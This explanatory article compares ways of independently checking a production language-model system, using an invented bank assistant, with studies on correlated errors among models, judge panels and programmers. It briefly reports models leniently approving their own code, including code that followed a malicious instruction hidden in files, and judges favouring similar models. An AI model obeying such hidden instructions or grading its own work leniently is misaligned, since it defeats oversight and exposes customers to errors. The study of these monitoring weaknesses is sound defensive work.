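# Independent review of language-model systems in production: a second model, a second team and a human sample compared

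## What is an independent challenge of a language-model system?

Independent challenge of a language-model system means that someone, or something, other than the system's builders looks for its errors while it runs. A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text, and organisations rarely run one bare. They wrap it in a product, with standing instructions (the prompt), documents for the model to look up, links to other software and filters on what goes in and out. That whole product is the system under review. "Challenge review" is a plain name for a standing arrangement that looks for errors in such a system and can get them fixed. ("Structural challenger", a grander phrase, has no settled definition.)

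In this invented example, a bank's customer-service assistant gives 10,000 answers a day, and 50 of them (0.5%) are materially wrong, meaning that a customer who acted on one could lose money or miss something the bank owes them. Some of the 50 are one-off slips, but others share a cause. For instance, the bank raised its fee for cash withdrawals abroad in the spring, but the old fee sheet stayed among the documents the assistant looks up, so the assistant now tells ten customers a day the old fee.

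### Why a test before launch is not enough

The bank tested the assistant before launch. The test gave a fair picture of how one version handled one set of questions on one day, but both the system and the questions change over time.

A language model does not always give the same answer to the same question. It builds its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with some randomness in the choice, which a setting called temperature controls. Replies often vary even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most likely token. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a test in which the company Thinking Machines Lab ran a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) attributes the variation to the provider's machines,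 which process requests in batches. The other requests in a batch slightly alter the numbers the model computes, and successive requests tend to land on different processors.

How much a system's outputs vary between identical runs depends on the model and the task. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) reports 16 runs per condition on financial tasks. At temperature zero, small models gave identical outputs every time, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B was only 12.5% consistent. At temperature 0.2, one small model still wrote identical summaries and database queries, but the consistency of its answers from retrieved documents fell to 56%. The bank assistant's whole job is to answer from retrieved documents, so it may later give a wrong answer to a question it got right in the launch test.

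A new product or a news story can also change what customers ask the assistant within a day, and staff keep editing the documents. Lenders have long had a slower version of this problem with credit scores, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Thomas, Ho and Scherer (2001), in *Time will tell*, pointed out that a score based on customers' behaviour typically takes two years of history to build, by which time the lender may be applying it to quite different people. Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, draw on their work validating language-model systems for financial institutions. They warn that results from before launch may not hold once users, documents, prompts, providers or market conditions change, and they would treat a benchmark score as one input to validation.

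Most of the bank's assistant runs on a model that belongs to a supplier, which can change it at will. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses its title phrase for changes that materially affect what users see but are not publicly disclosed. DeepSeek, for instance, has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 for a series of different underlying versions. All nine providers in the paper's sample offered dated version names that customers can specify, but only two published a central list of which dated version each general name currently refers to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they reach is the one in the published safety evaluation. With ordinary software components, by contrast, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that a company explicitly adopts a new version after testing it.

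Such changes are not rare. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 live model services for more than four months and compared the probabilities that each model gave for the first token of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes, on 29 of the services. Some may have been changes in hardware or serving software, which the method cannot distinguish from a new model. The method costs about 14 cents a year per service at GPT-4.1's prices, but it works only where the provider returns those probabilities. It can show only that something changed, so someone still has to check the answers to find out whether they got worse.

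### Expertise, independence and standing

Bank supervisors call rigorous checking of a model "effective challenge". It was a guiding principle of the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which the US Federal Reserve and Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) wrote for the statistical models that banks use to grant credit, price securities and set aside capital. The two supervisors defined it as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and "produce appropriate changes", and they made it depend on incentives, competence and influence. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the 2011 text and does not cover generative AI, lists nearly the same conditions: expertise, independence and standing.

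Reviewing the bank's assistant takes expertise in both how language models fail and the bank's terms. Even an excellent engineer who has never seen the fee schedule will approve an answer that quotes the old withdrawal fee.

Independence means the reviewer has no stake in the verdict. The 2011 guidance treats independence as a means of getting the incentives right. Separate reporting lines may support it, but the test is "actions and outcomes". Under the guidance, developers may do some of the validation work themselves, so long as an independent party reviews that work critically and adds its own tests.

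Standing is the power to get something changed, and it is the condition for independent challenge that organisations can most easily fake. The Federal Reserve and OCC suggested a good test of standing, which is to look for cases where a model or its use changed because of a validator's findings. A team that writes many incisive reports still fails this test if none of them leads to a change.

The same guidance gives a reason to doubt that the bank could just wait for complaints. The supervisors warned that business managers who use a model tend to challenge only the parts that affect them, and seldom dispute a result that works in their favour. Customers probably behave the same way. Someone who is told that withdrawals abroad cost less than they do has no reason to object until the statement arrives.

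### From challenger models to free text

Lenders also have an older, more literal challenger. In a champion/challenger test, as Thomas and colleagues describe it, the lender splits its customers at random, keeps most of them on the existing policy (the champion) and tries a new one (the challenger) on a much smaller group until it is clear which works better. The random split makes the result trustworthy because the policy is then the only systematic difference between the groups. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling*, a 2007 chapter from the US deposit insurer's manual for examiners of card lenders, describes software that runs such tests on live accounts. In *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management*, the credit-scoring company FICO dates the launch of its system to the mid-1980s.

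A closely related practice is to run two models on the same cases and compare their results, which the 2011 guidance calls benchmarking. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* adds that a retired model can serve as the challenger. Benchmarking is the closest precedent for having one language model check another.

Credit-scoring models are manageable to compare because each model gives the same borrower a number, and the lender later learns whether that borrower turned out good or bad. Thomas and colleagues give a common rule that counts a customer as bad if payments are 90 days overdue at the end of an outcome period, often a year. The lender can then summarize each model's record in one figure and compare the two. *Why Convert to Newer Scoring Models*, a page by the credit-score seller VantageScore, names two common figures, the Gini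 coefficient and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. Both measure how well a score separates the borrowers who later turned out good from those who turned out bad.

Free text offers neither the number to compare nor the later event to check it against. *How to validate AI outputs without a right answer?* (Informa Connect, 2026) notes that if you ask a language model the same question twice, "you get two different paragraphs, both defensible." Suppose a customer asks what it costs to use a card abroad. One system replies that purchases are free, and another adds that cash withdrawals cost 2%. Neither reply contains a false statement, and whether the shorter one is materially wrong depends on whether the customer planned to withdraw cash. No later repayment record will settle that question, so someone has to judge, and the judge can be wrong. Often the judge is another language model, which,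 as the article also points out, may fail in the same places as the first.

Agreement between two systems can also be misleading. The Federal Reserve and OCC cautioned that a mismatch with a benchmark does not prove the model wrong, and that a good match can give a bank "a false degree of comfort". For example, if the assistant and its challenger both use the old fee sheet, they will give the same wrong fee.

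### The three designs

In the second-model design, another language model, or another session of the same one, checks the outputs. At the bank, every draft answer goes first to a model from a different supplier, along with the customer's question and the documents the assistant used. The second model uses written criteria to mark the draft right or wrong. If it marks the draft wrong, a human agent takes over the conversation.

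In the second-team design, people outside the team that built the system examine and test it. The bank has four such reviewers in its risk department, who report to the chief risk officer rather than to the head of digital products. They spend two weeks of every quarter reading the assistant's prompt and document store, asking it awkward questions and going through its logs. They can delay a new release until the builders fix the problems the reviewers found. Real banks do similar work. *Model validation of a generative-artificial-intelligence-based avatar for customer support in banking* (Gerhard, Gombert and colleagues, 2026) describes a validation framework for Ava, the customer-service avatar of the German bank Commerzbank. It concludes that systems from vendors inherently carry more residual risk, partly because the validators cannot see inside them.

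In the human-sample design, people read outputs selected by a rule fixed in advance. Every night a program at the bank draws 200 of the day's answers at random, and the next morning readers from the complaints department check each one against the current terms and fees. The rule matters as much as the reading, because if the builders chose the 200 answers, or the readers took only those that customers had complained about, the share of wrong answers would be a poor estimate of the share among the other 9,800.

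In this set-up, only the second model reviews answers before the customer sees them, so it has seconds to decide and each false alarm delays a customer. The readers review answers a day later and the risk team may do so months later, which gives them time to think, but by then the customer already has the answer. The bank could also run the second model overnight on the day's log. The check could then be slower and more thorough, but it could not stop a bad answer from reaching the customer.

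Blocking a wrong answer is different from finding the fault that caused it. When the second model blocks a draft with the wrong withdrawal fee, it protects one customer, but the assistant still uses the old fee sheet and will produce another ten wrong drafts tomorrow, which the second model may or may not catch. To find the fault, somebody has to notice that several wrong answers share a cause, and then get that cause removed. The second model's marks can help, but the model can't get the fee sheet replaced itself. That requires a person who checks the marks for a common cause and has the authority to replace the sheet.

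### Four rates, with the bank's numbers

Suppose that on a typical day the second model marks 40 of the 50 incorrect answers as wrong, along with 199 correct ones.

| | Marked wrong | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materially wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 239 | 9,761 | 10,000 |

The error rate is the share of outputs that are materially wrong, here 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. It depends on the assistant, not the reviewer. The detection rate, which statisticians call sensitivity, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer marks as wrong, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer marks as wrong, here 199 of 9,950, or 2%. It equals one minus the specificity. Because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 199 to 1, even a 2% false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than detections, and only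 about one in six marked outputs is wrong.

The bank never sees this table. Among the answers the second model passed, the bank cannot tell the ten wrong ones from the 9,751 correct ones, so it can estimate the detection rate only with a further check.

Detection power is the probability that a review finds a fault of a stated size within a stated time. For example, the old fee sheet spoils ten answers a day, and each has a 2% chance of landing in the readers' random daily sample of 200. The chance that the sample misses all ten is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, so the readers have an 18% chance of seeing the fault on any given day. Over a week, the sheet spoils 70 answers, and the chance of missing them all falls to 0.98⁷⁰, or 24%. The sample's detection power for this fault is therefore 76% within a week if the readers recognise every wrong fee they see, and 68% if they recognise only four in five.

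Because the second model reads every answer, it would almost certainly flag a wrong fee on the first day if it had an independent 80% chance of catching each one. But if it checks answers against the same old fee sheet, it will pass all ten wrong fees every day for as long as that sheet stays in place. Those could be exactly the ten in the table. A reviewer can detect 80% of faults overall and still never detect a shared fault, which is one that the system makes and the reviewer also misses.

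### Cost, independence and detection power

The designs should be compared on these three measures. Cost includes both the reviewer and the people who deal with its output. If a person needs three minutes to check one answer, the nightly sample takes ten hours to check. Checking the second model's 199 false alarms takes almost as long, even though that design seems to need no people.

A reviewer's independence depends on both its incentives and the sources of its mistakes, and it can be independent in one respect but not the other. The second model has no financial stake in the assistant's success, but it may have been trained on much of the same text and may use the same documents, so it may make the same mistakes. A colleague of the builders may know the new fee and so be able to spot a wrong answer about it, but prefer not to make trouble. The bank is paying for detection power, the ability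 to find faults, which is harder to measure than either kind of independence because measuring it requires some knowledge of faults that nobody has found yet.

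## When do two reviewers miss the same errors?

The bank can make reviewers organisationally independent by deciding who reviews the assistant, whom they report to and who pays them. To find out whether the reviewers' mistakes are also independent, it has to examine the errors each of them misses.

### Independence on the organisation chart

Software engineers have standard terms for organisational independence. The 2004 edition of standard 1012 on checking software, published by the professional body IEEE (2005), divides independence into three parts. Technical independence means that the reviewers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem and the solution. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation runs the review, chooses what to examine and how, and reports its findings without needing the developers' approval. Financial independence means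 that the developers do not control the review budget, so they cannot block an unwelcome investigation by withholding money. IEEE (2025) has since published a new edition of the standard. NASA's *SWE-141*, a rule for the agency's largest and riskiest projects, requires all three kinds of independence and excludes any reviewer whose company is associated with the developer.

Few organisations go that far. IEEE also describes "internal" review, in which the developer's own organisation supplies the reviewers, preferably people who didn't build the system. They know the system well, but they are less independent in all three ways. The bank's risk team is somewhat more independent because it has its own chain of command and, if the chief risk officer controls the money, its own budget. But it still works for the same company and reads the same documents. IEEE warns that internal reviewers can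 overlook an error because they share "the same assumptions or development environment" that hid it from the developers.

The standard also allows reviewers to share some tools with the developers, but only if they first check the tools for errors that could hide errors in the software. The bank's document store is one such shared tool. A second model from another supplier, run by separate staff on a separate budget, would look fully independent, but it would still approve the old withdrawal fee if it checked the fee against the old sheet.

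IEEE was less concerned about similar errors that arise separately, even though experiments in the 1980s had already given good reason to doubt that such errors are unlikely. In its advice on comparing a program with a separately built prototype, it acknowledged that an error in the prototype could mask a similar one in the program, but thought two independent sources were unlikely to produce them.

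### The joint miss rate

Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of wrong outputs that two reviewers miss. The joint miss rate, the share that both of them pass, is

m₁·m₂ + φ·√(m₁(1−m₁)·m₂(1−m₂))

Here φ (phi) is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses across all the wrong outputs. It is 0 if the misses are independent, 1 if both reviewers miss exactly the same outputs, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. The formula rearranges the definition of a correlation. The first term is the value if the misses were independent, and the second is the covariance of the misses.

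If two reviewers each miss 30% of wrong outputs and their misses are independent, 9% of wrong outputs (0.3 × 0.3) get past both. If the correlation between their misses, φ, is 0.5, the share rises to 19.5% (0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21). The table applies the formula to the bank's 50 wrong answers a day, of which each reviewer alone would miss 15.

| φ | Joint miss rate | Wrong answers a day that both pass | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses |
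|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 4.5 | 30% |
| 0.2 | 13.2% | 6.6 | 44% |
| 0.39 | 17.2% | 8.6 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 9.8 | 65% |
| 1 | 30% | 15 | 100% |

The last column matters most to someone deciding whether to pay for a second reviewer, because the bank needs that reviewer only for the wrong answers the first one misses. Tested alone, the second reviewer catches 70% of wrong answers, but if φ is 0.5, it catches only 35% of those the first reviewer missed.

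Correlation also increases joint misses proportionally more for good reviewers than for poor ones. Two independent reviewers who each miss 5% of wrong answers would jointly miss 0.25% of them. With a φ of 0.5, they would jointly miss 2.6%, about ten times as many. The same correlation only roughly doubled the joint misses of the reviewers who each miss 30%. A bank that multiplies two low miss rates can therefore underestimate joint misses by a factor of ten.

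### Why separate reviewers fail together

Differences in how hard errors are to spot are enough to make φ positive, even if reviewers don't confer or copy from each other. Eckhardt and Lee worked this out in 1985 for separately written programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, summarise the reasoning: all the programmers work from the same finite, sometimes ambiguous specification, and those with similar training or reference books tend to misread it in the same places.

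Let θ be the chance that a reviewer drawn at random from a large pool misses a particular wrong answer. Two reviewers drawn separately both miss that answer with probability θ². Over all the wrong answers, the joint miss rate is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ. The square of the average θ is the joint miss rate we would expect if the reviewers' errors were independent. Since variance is never negative, the actual rate can't be lower than this, and it is higher whenever θ differs between answers.

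For example, suppose half of the bank's wrong answers are easy to spot, and each reviewer misses 10% of them. The other half are hard, and each reviewer misses 50% of those. Each reviewer still misses 30% overall. Both reviewers miss the same 1% of the easy ones and the same 25% of the hard ones, which is 13% of all the wrong answers. This gives a φ of about 0.19, even though the reviewers behave independently on each answer.

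A shared source of information has a much larger effect. Suppose both reviewers rely on the old fee sheet, so they always pass the ten answers that give its wrong fees. Each also misses one in eight of the other 40 wrong answers, independently of the other reviewer. Each again misses 15 of the 50, but they now jointly miss between ten and eleven a day, and φ is 0.58. The bank could prevent most of these joint misses by giving one reviewer a current fee sheet, without changing either reviewer.

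Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989 to versions developed by different methods. If what is hard for one method is easy for another, the joint miss rate can fall below the independent figure. Suppose one reviewer misses 10% of one half of the wrong answers and 50% of the other half, and a second reviewer has the opposite pattern. Each misses 30% overall, which would give a joint miss rate of 9% if their misses were independent, but they jointly miss only 5% of each half. The theory therefore supports choosing reviewers who find different things difficult, which is a stronger condition than having different names or employers. It doesn't establish whether any two real reviewers meet that condition.

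### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Independence of error mattered in practice in the 1980s because of N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on the same input, and the majority output is used. Two-version systems already controlled the wing slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg. Some supporters also proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions and accepting any output on which they agreed, with no other check. This is close to trusting a language model's answer because a second model has approved it.

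*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the screening would not remove common faults. The researchers then ran every program on the same million random cases and compared its 241 outputs per case with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

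Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right in 99% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates. The difference was 100 standard deviations. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles themselves, which is untrue at limited precision. More than one had handled only one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. The common faults the researchers analysed appeared at both universities, so local teaching did not explain them. When the researchers asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory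 would predict.

The result drew years of criticism from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said that the experiment measured a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", that the problem was small, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They thought a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment at UCLA, the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

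Knight and Leveson replied that the study should have counted joint failures rather than identical faults, because voting fails when programs fail on the same input. In their own experiment, many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs. They found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested whether failures were independent. They also argued that the study's 64-page specification fixed so much of the design that the versions had little room to differ.

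Knight and Leveson's best evidence was a later experiment led by NASA, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. By their account, it used 20 programs and a method close to UCLA's, one of the critics took part, and it also found that failures were not independent. This is a fairly good answer to the charge of casual programming. It doesn't show that a better process could never reduce shared faults, and Knight and Leveson didn't claim that, limiting their conclusion to the one problem they had studied.

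They didn't conclude that redundancy was useless either. In their reply, they put the average failure rate at 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a group of three that voted, a more than 15-fold improvement. They objected to calculating a system's reliability as if its programs failed independently. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates the most critical software needs.

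Knight and Leveson suggested that shared faults might be the ones most likely to survive debugging and testing, since whoever designs the tests may have the same blind spots as the programmers. If so, the errors left in the bank's assistant after its launch tests are disproportionately ones that people and tools like the bank's tend to miss, and φ for those errors could be higher than the φ measured in a trial on ordinary errors.

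### Language models repeat the experiment

Ron and colleagues have rerun the 1986 experiment with coding agents, which are language models equipped to write and run software. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the screening. At least two programs failed together in 429 of a million test cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The researchers traced many of these joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting again reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

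*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider test, in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. It compares the benefit of voting among the programs with the benefit expected if they failed independently. Groups of three and five programs from different models achieved only 43% and 44% of the expected benefit, and groups from a single model achieved less than 30%. Using different models helped far more than changing the programming language or the prompt, but it left over half of the expected benefit unrealised.

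Writing a program differs from checking an answer, so evidence about how models answer questions is more relevant. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On the HELM leaderboard, which had 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

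Unlike φ, this figure measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, and leaves out how often both are wrong. Comparing it with random choice also makes the agreement look slightly more surprising than it is, because question-writers design some wrong options to be tempting. But the figure is relevant to a checker. If the assistant wrongly quotes a withdrawal fee of 1% and the bank's second model mistakenly believes the fee is 3%, the second model will still mark the draft wrong, though for a bad reason. It will miss the error if it also believes the fee is 1%.

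Kim and colleagues found that more accurate pairs of models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even after accounting for models that came from the same company. Accuracy mattered more than a shared company on HELM, but less than a shared company or architecture on the Hugging Face data. When the researchers used some models to judge others, each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

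*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger agreement in a specialised field. Models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

### Similarity beyond what accuracy explains

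Simple agreement is a poor measure of whether two models think alike, because accurate models agree on all the questions that both get right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, defined a measure that allows for this, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA):

κₚ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

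Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would choose the same option, averaged over all questions. For each question, that chance is the product of the two models' probabilities for an option, summed over all the options. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. It assumes that each model gives the correct option its average probability for correct options and splits the rest evenly among the wrong ones. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than their accuracy explains, and the maximum is 1.

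If two models are each right on 90% of four-option questions, always fully confident, and unrelated, they would both be right 81% of the time and give the same wrong answer 0.3% of the time, so their expected agreement is 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, CAPA is (0.900 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. The raw 90% agreement makes the models look almost identical, but most of it is expected from their accuracy alone.

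Goel and colleagues used this measure on nine judges that marked free-text answers from 39 models without access to the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the link remained after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Replacing a judge that favours its own outputs with a different model may therefore reduce the bias without removing it.

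They also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that CAPA rose with capability. Harder questions explained little of the rise. They acknowledge that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and that they found a correlation without proving that similarity causes the favouritism. The models they tested are also old by now. Both this study and Kim and colleagues' found more shared error in better models, so there is no obvious reason to expect newer models to be more independent, but only new measurements can settle that.

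### How many votes is a panel worth?

If two models share some errors, an organisation might try nine. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information such a panel contains. The formula comes from survey sampling, where people from the same household or district give partly redundant answers. For k judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of φ,

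effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

Nine judges count as nine independent votes when φ is 0, but as only one when φ is 1. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and had an average φ of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The formula also limits the total to 1/φ, so it would stay below 2.6 however many judges with that correlation were added.

The nine judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If judges with the same individual accuracy had made independent errors, their majority vote would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

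A cautious organisation might send every item on which the judges disagree to a person instead of accepting the majority verdict. That person would have had to read 681 of Kohli's 1,000 items, and the judges would still have been wrong on about 29 of the 319 they agreed on. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so a bank's disagreement rate would probably be far lower. But the unanimous errors are more troubling, because nothing in the panel's output distinguishes them from correct answers.

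How difficult people find an item explains little of the panel's shortfall. When Kohli grouped the items by how much human annotators disagreed about them, the grouping accounted for only 7% of the shortfall, and a finer grouping for 13.5%. The models seem to share habits of their own, such as often reporting contradictions where people found none. This is compatible with Eckhardt and Lee's theory, in which difficulty is relative to the pool of reviewers, so an item can be hard for language models even if most people find it easy.

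Kohli also tried to improve the panel. New wording and a higher temperature made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation. More complex ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, except for one unstable method that did better on one dataset and worse on another. A separate test on pairs of chatbot answers gave a similar estimate of two effective votes, so the result is not limited to sentence puzzles.

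*SynthAVE* (2026) found nearly the same number in online retail, where a panel of 21 model and prompt combinations was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still outperformed each of its members, so combining correlated judges can be worthwhile.

The two studies differ on how much a change of supplier helps. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 between judges of the same family and 0.34 between families. The difference was much smaller in Kohli's main test, at roughly 0.44 against 0.39, and the most similar pair came from rival companies, Anthropic and Google. For two reviewers who each miss 30% of errors, the *SynthAVE* figures would mean a joint miss rate of 20% within a family and 16% across families, both well above the 9% expected if their misses were independent. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) likewise found that a same-model and a different-model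 reviewer caught only partly overlapping sets of planted errors.

These joint miss rates are rough guides. Both studies computed φ over all items and counted false alarms as errors as well as misses, whereas the joint miss rate needs the correlation of misses among wrong outputs only. The effective number of votes also describes majority voting, but a bank that stops an answer whenever either reviewer objects needs to know how many errors both reviewers miss. That rule catches more errors but also produces more false alarms.

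### People's errors

The 27 programmers showed that people share errors too. The most experienced real-time programmer among them, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that shared several faults with other people's. A second human reader may therefore miss the same errors as the first, particularly if both had the same training and use the same reference sheet.

Kohli found that human panels on the same sentence tasks were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the panels of models. The evidence for this is thin. Kohli drew ten labels per item from the pooled answers of 100 annotators and treated the annotators as interchangeable, so the estimate cannot show whether particular people share blind spots. The comparison also favours people because the correct answer was whatever most of the 100 annotators had chosen. If most of them made the same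 mistake, the method treated it as correct and marked the models wrong for disagreeing.

There is even less evidence on whether people and models miss the same errors. In Kohli's data, the models disagreed somewhat more on items that divided people, with a correlation of 0.30. This suggests that people and models find partly different items difficult, which is the condition under which combining reviewers helps most in Littlewood and Miller's theory. However, Goel and colleagues cite earlier work in which image-recognition models trained on more data made mistakes more like people's. None of these studies measured how often a human reader and a language model both pass the same wrong answer from a system in production, which the bank needs to know.

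How the bank organises the work will also affect that number. Its complaints readers check answers against the current terms and fees, so they can catch the old withdrawal fee even if they are otherwise no better at finding errors than the second model. If they saw the model's verdict first, some would defer to it (automation bias) and miss the same errors.

The bank could estimate φ for its own reviewers by planting known errors among the answers and having the second model and the readers judge the same answers separately. Suppose it plants 100 errors and both miss 17. The 95% margin of error on that joint miss rate is about plus or minus seven percentage points. That is narrow enough to cast doubt on the 9% expected if two reviewers who each miss 30% erred independently, but too wide to estimate φ precisely. The test also covers only the kinds of error the bank thinks to plant. For example,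 if nobody there knows that the old fee sheet is still in the document store, nobody will plant the kind of error it causes.

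## What does a second model catch, and what does it miss?

An organisation that wants one model to check another has to decide which model to use, what to show it, what to ask it and what to do when it flags a problem. Each decision affects which errors the check can find. The cheapest option is to use the same model again.

### The same model in a fresh session

When someone asks a chatbot "are you sure?", the model reviews its own answer. It does so within the same conversation, which makes its judgment more lenient.

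Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Self-Attribution Bias* by asking ten models to rate how correct or risky code or other actions were, and varying where in the conversation each item appeared. When a model rated its own code in a new conversation, as if a user had pasted it in, the ratings separated working from failing code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the code one turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in the same reply.

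AUROC is the probability that the reviewer rates a randomly chosen wrong output as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. For a reviewer that only marks outputs right or wrong, AUROC is the average of the detection rate and the share of correct outputs that the reviewer passes. The bank's second model detects 80% of wrong outputs and passes 98% of correct ones, so its AUROC would be 0.89.

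In one test, a model was five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files if it rated the code in the same conversation where the code was written. Telling the model who had written the code made little difference. On the coding tasks, the effect of sharing a conversation shrank or disappeared when the code came from another model. A developer who tests self-checking on a fixed set of old examples will therefore probably overestimate how well it works.

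A fresh session avoids this problem. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) describes a procedure in which the user copies the finished text, without the conversation that produced it, into a new session of the same model. The user asks for factual errors, contradictions, things that would not work in practice, passages a reader could misunderstand, and omissions. The user then takes the findings back to the original session, or to another new one, and corrects the text. At the bank, where a customer is waiting, a flagged draft would go to a human agent instead.

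The evidence that a fresh session finds more errors is weak. In Song's experiment it did clearly better than a second review in the original conversation, but not significantly better than a single review there. The first version of the paper reported an advantage over both. Song later found that the fresh session had come first in only one of three runs, and excluded one run of the single reviews whose records could not be verified. A fresh session takes only one extra call, so the bank may as well use one, but it shouldn't expect to find many more errors.

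Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't solve the problem either. *From weeks to a day*, Saberidokht's account of how Airbnb tests its language-model systems, reports that scores from the same judge model moved by about 1% between runs on the same data. A majority vote over several runs removes some of that noise, but it converges on the model's usual verdict, which may be wrong. If the model usually accepts the old withdrawal fee, a majority vote over ten runs will usually accept it too.

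### A model from another developer

Song's later paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, adds reviewers from other developers to the same experiment. It distinguishes four kinds of independence. A reviewer has context independence if it does not see the conversation that produced the text, and temporal independence if it reviews once, with no memory of earlier reviews. It has structural independence if its role is not subordinate to the writer's, and model independence if it is a different model from the writer. The experimenter can also withhold the user's original request from the reviewer.

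Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the same model planted five errors in each artifact, 150 in all, including false facts, internal contradictions and missing functions. Song then compared ten review conditions, running three reviews of each artifact under each condition, for 900 sessions in total. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors by line number, keywords and error type.

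| Reviewer | What it saw | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Request and text | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Text only | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text only | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude, fresh session | Text only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Claude, same session | Whole conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
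| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text only | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Request and text | 24.9% | 30.6% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Request and text | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0% |
| Claude, fresh session as a sub-agent | Request and text | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Claude, second look in the same session | Conversation and first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

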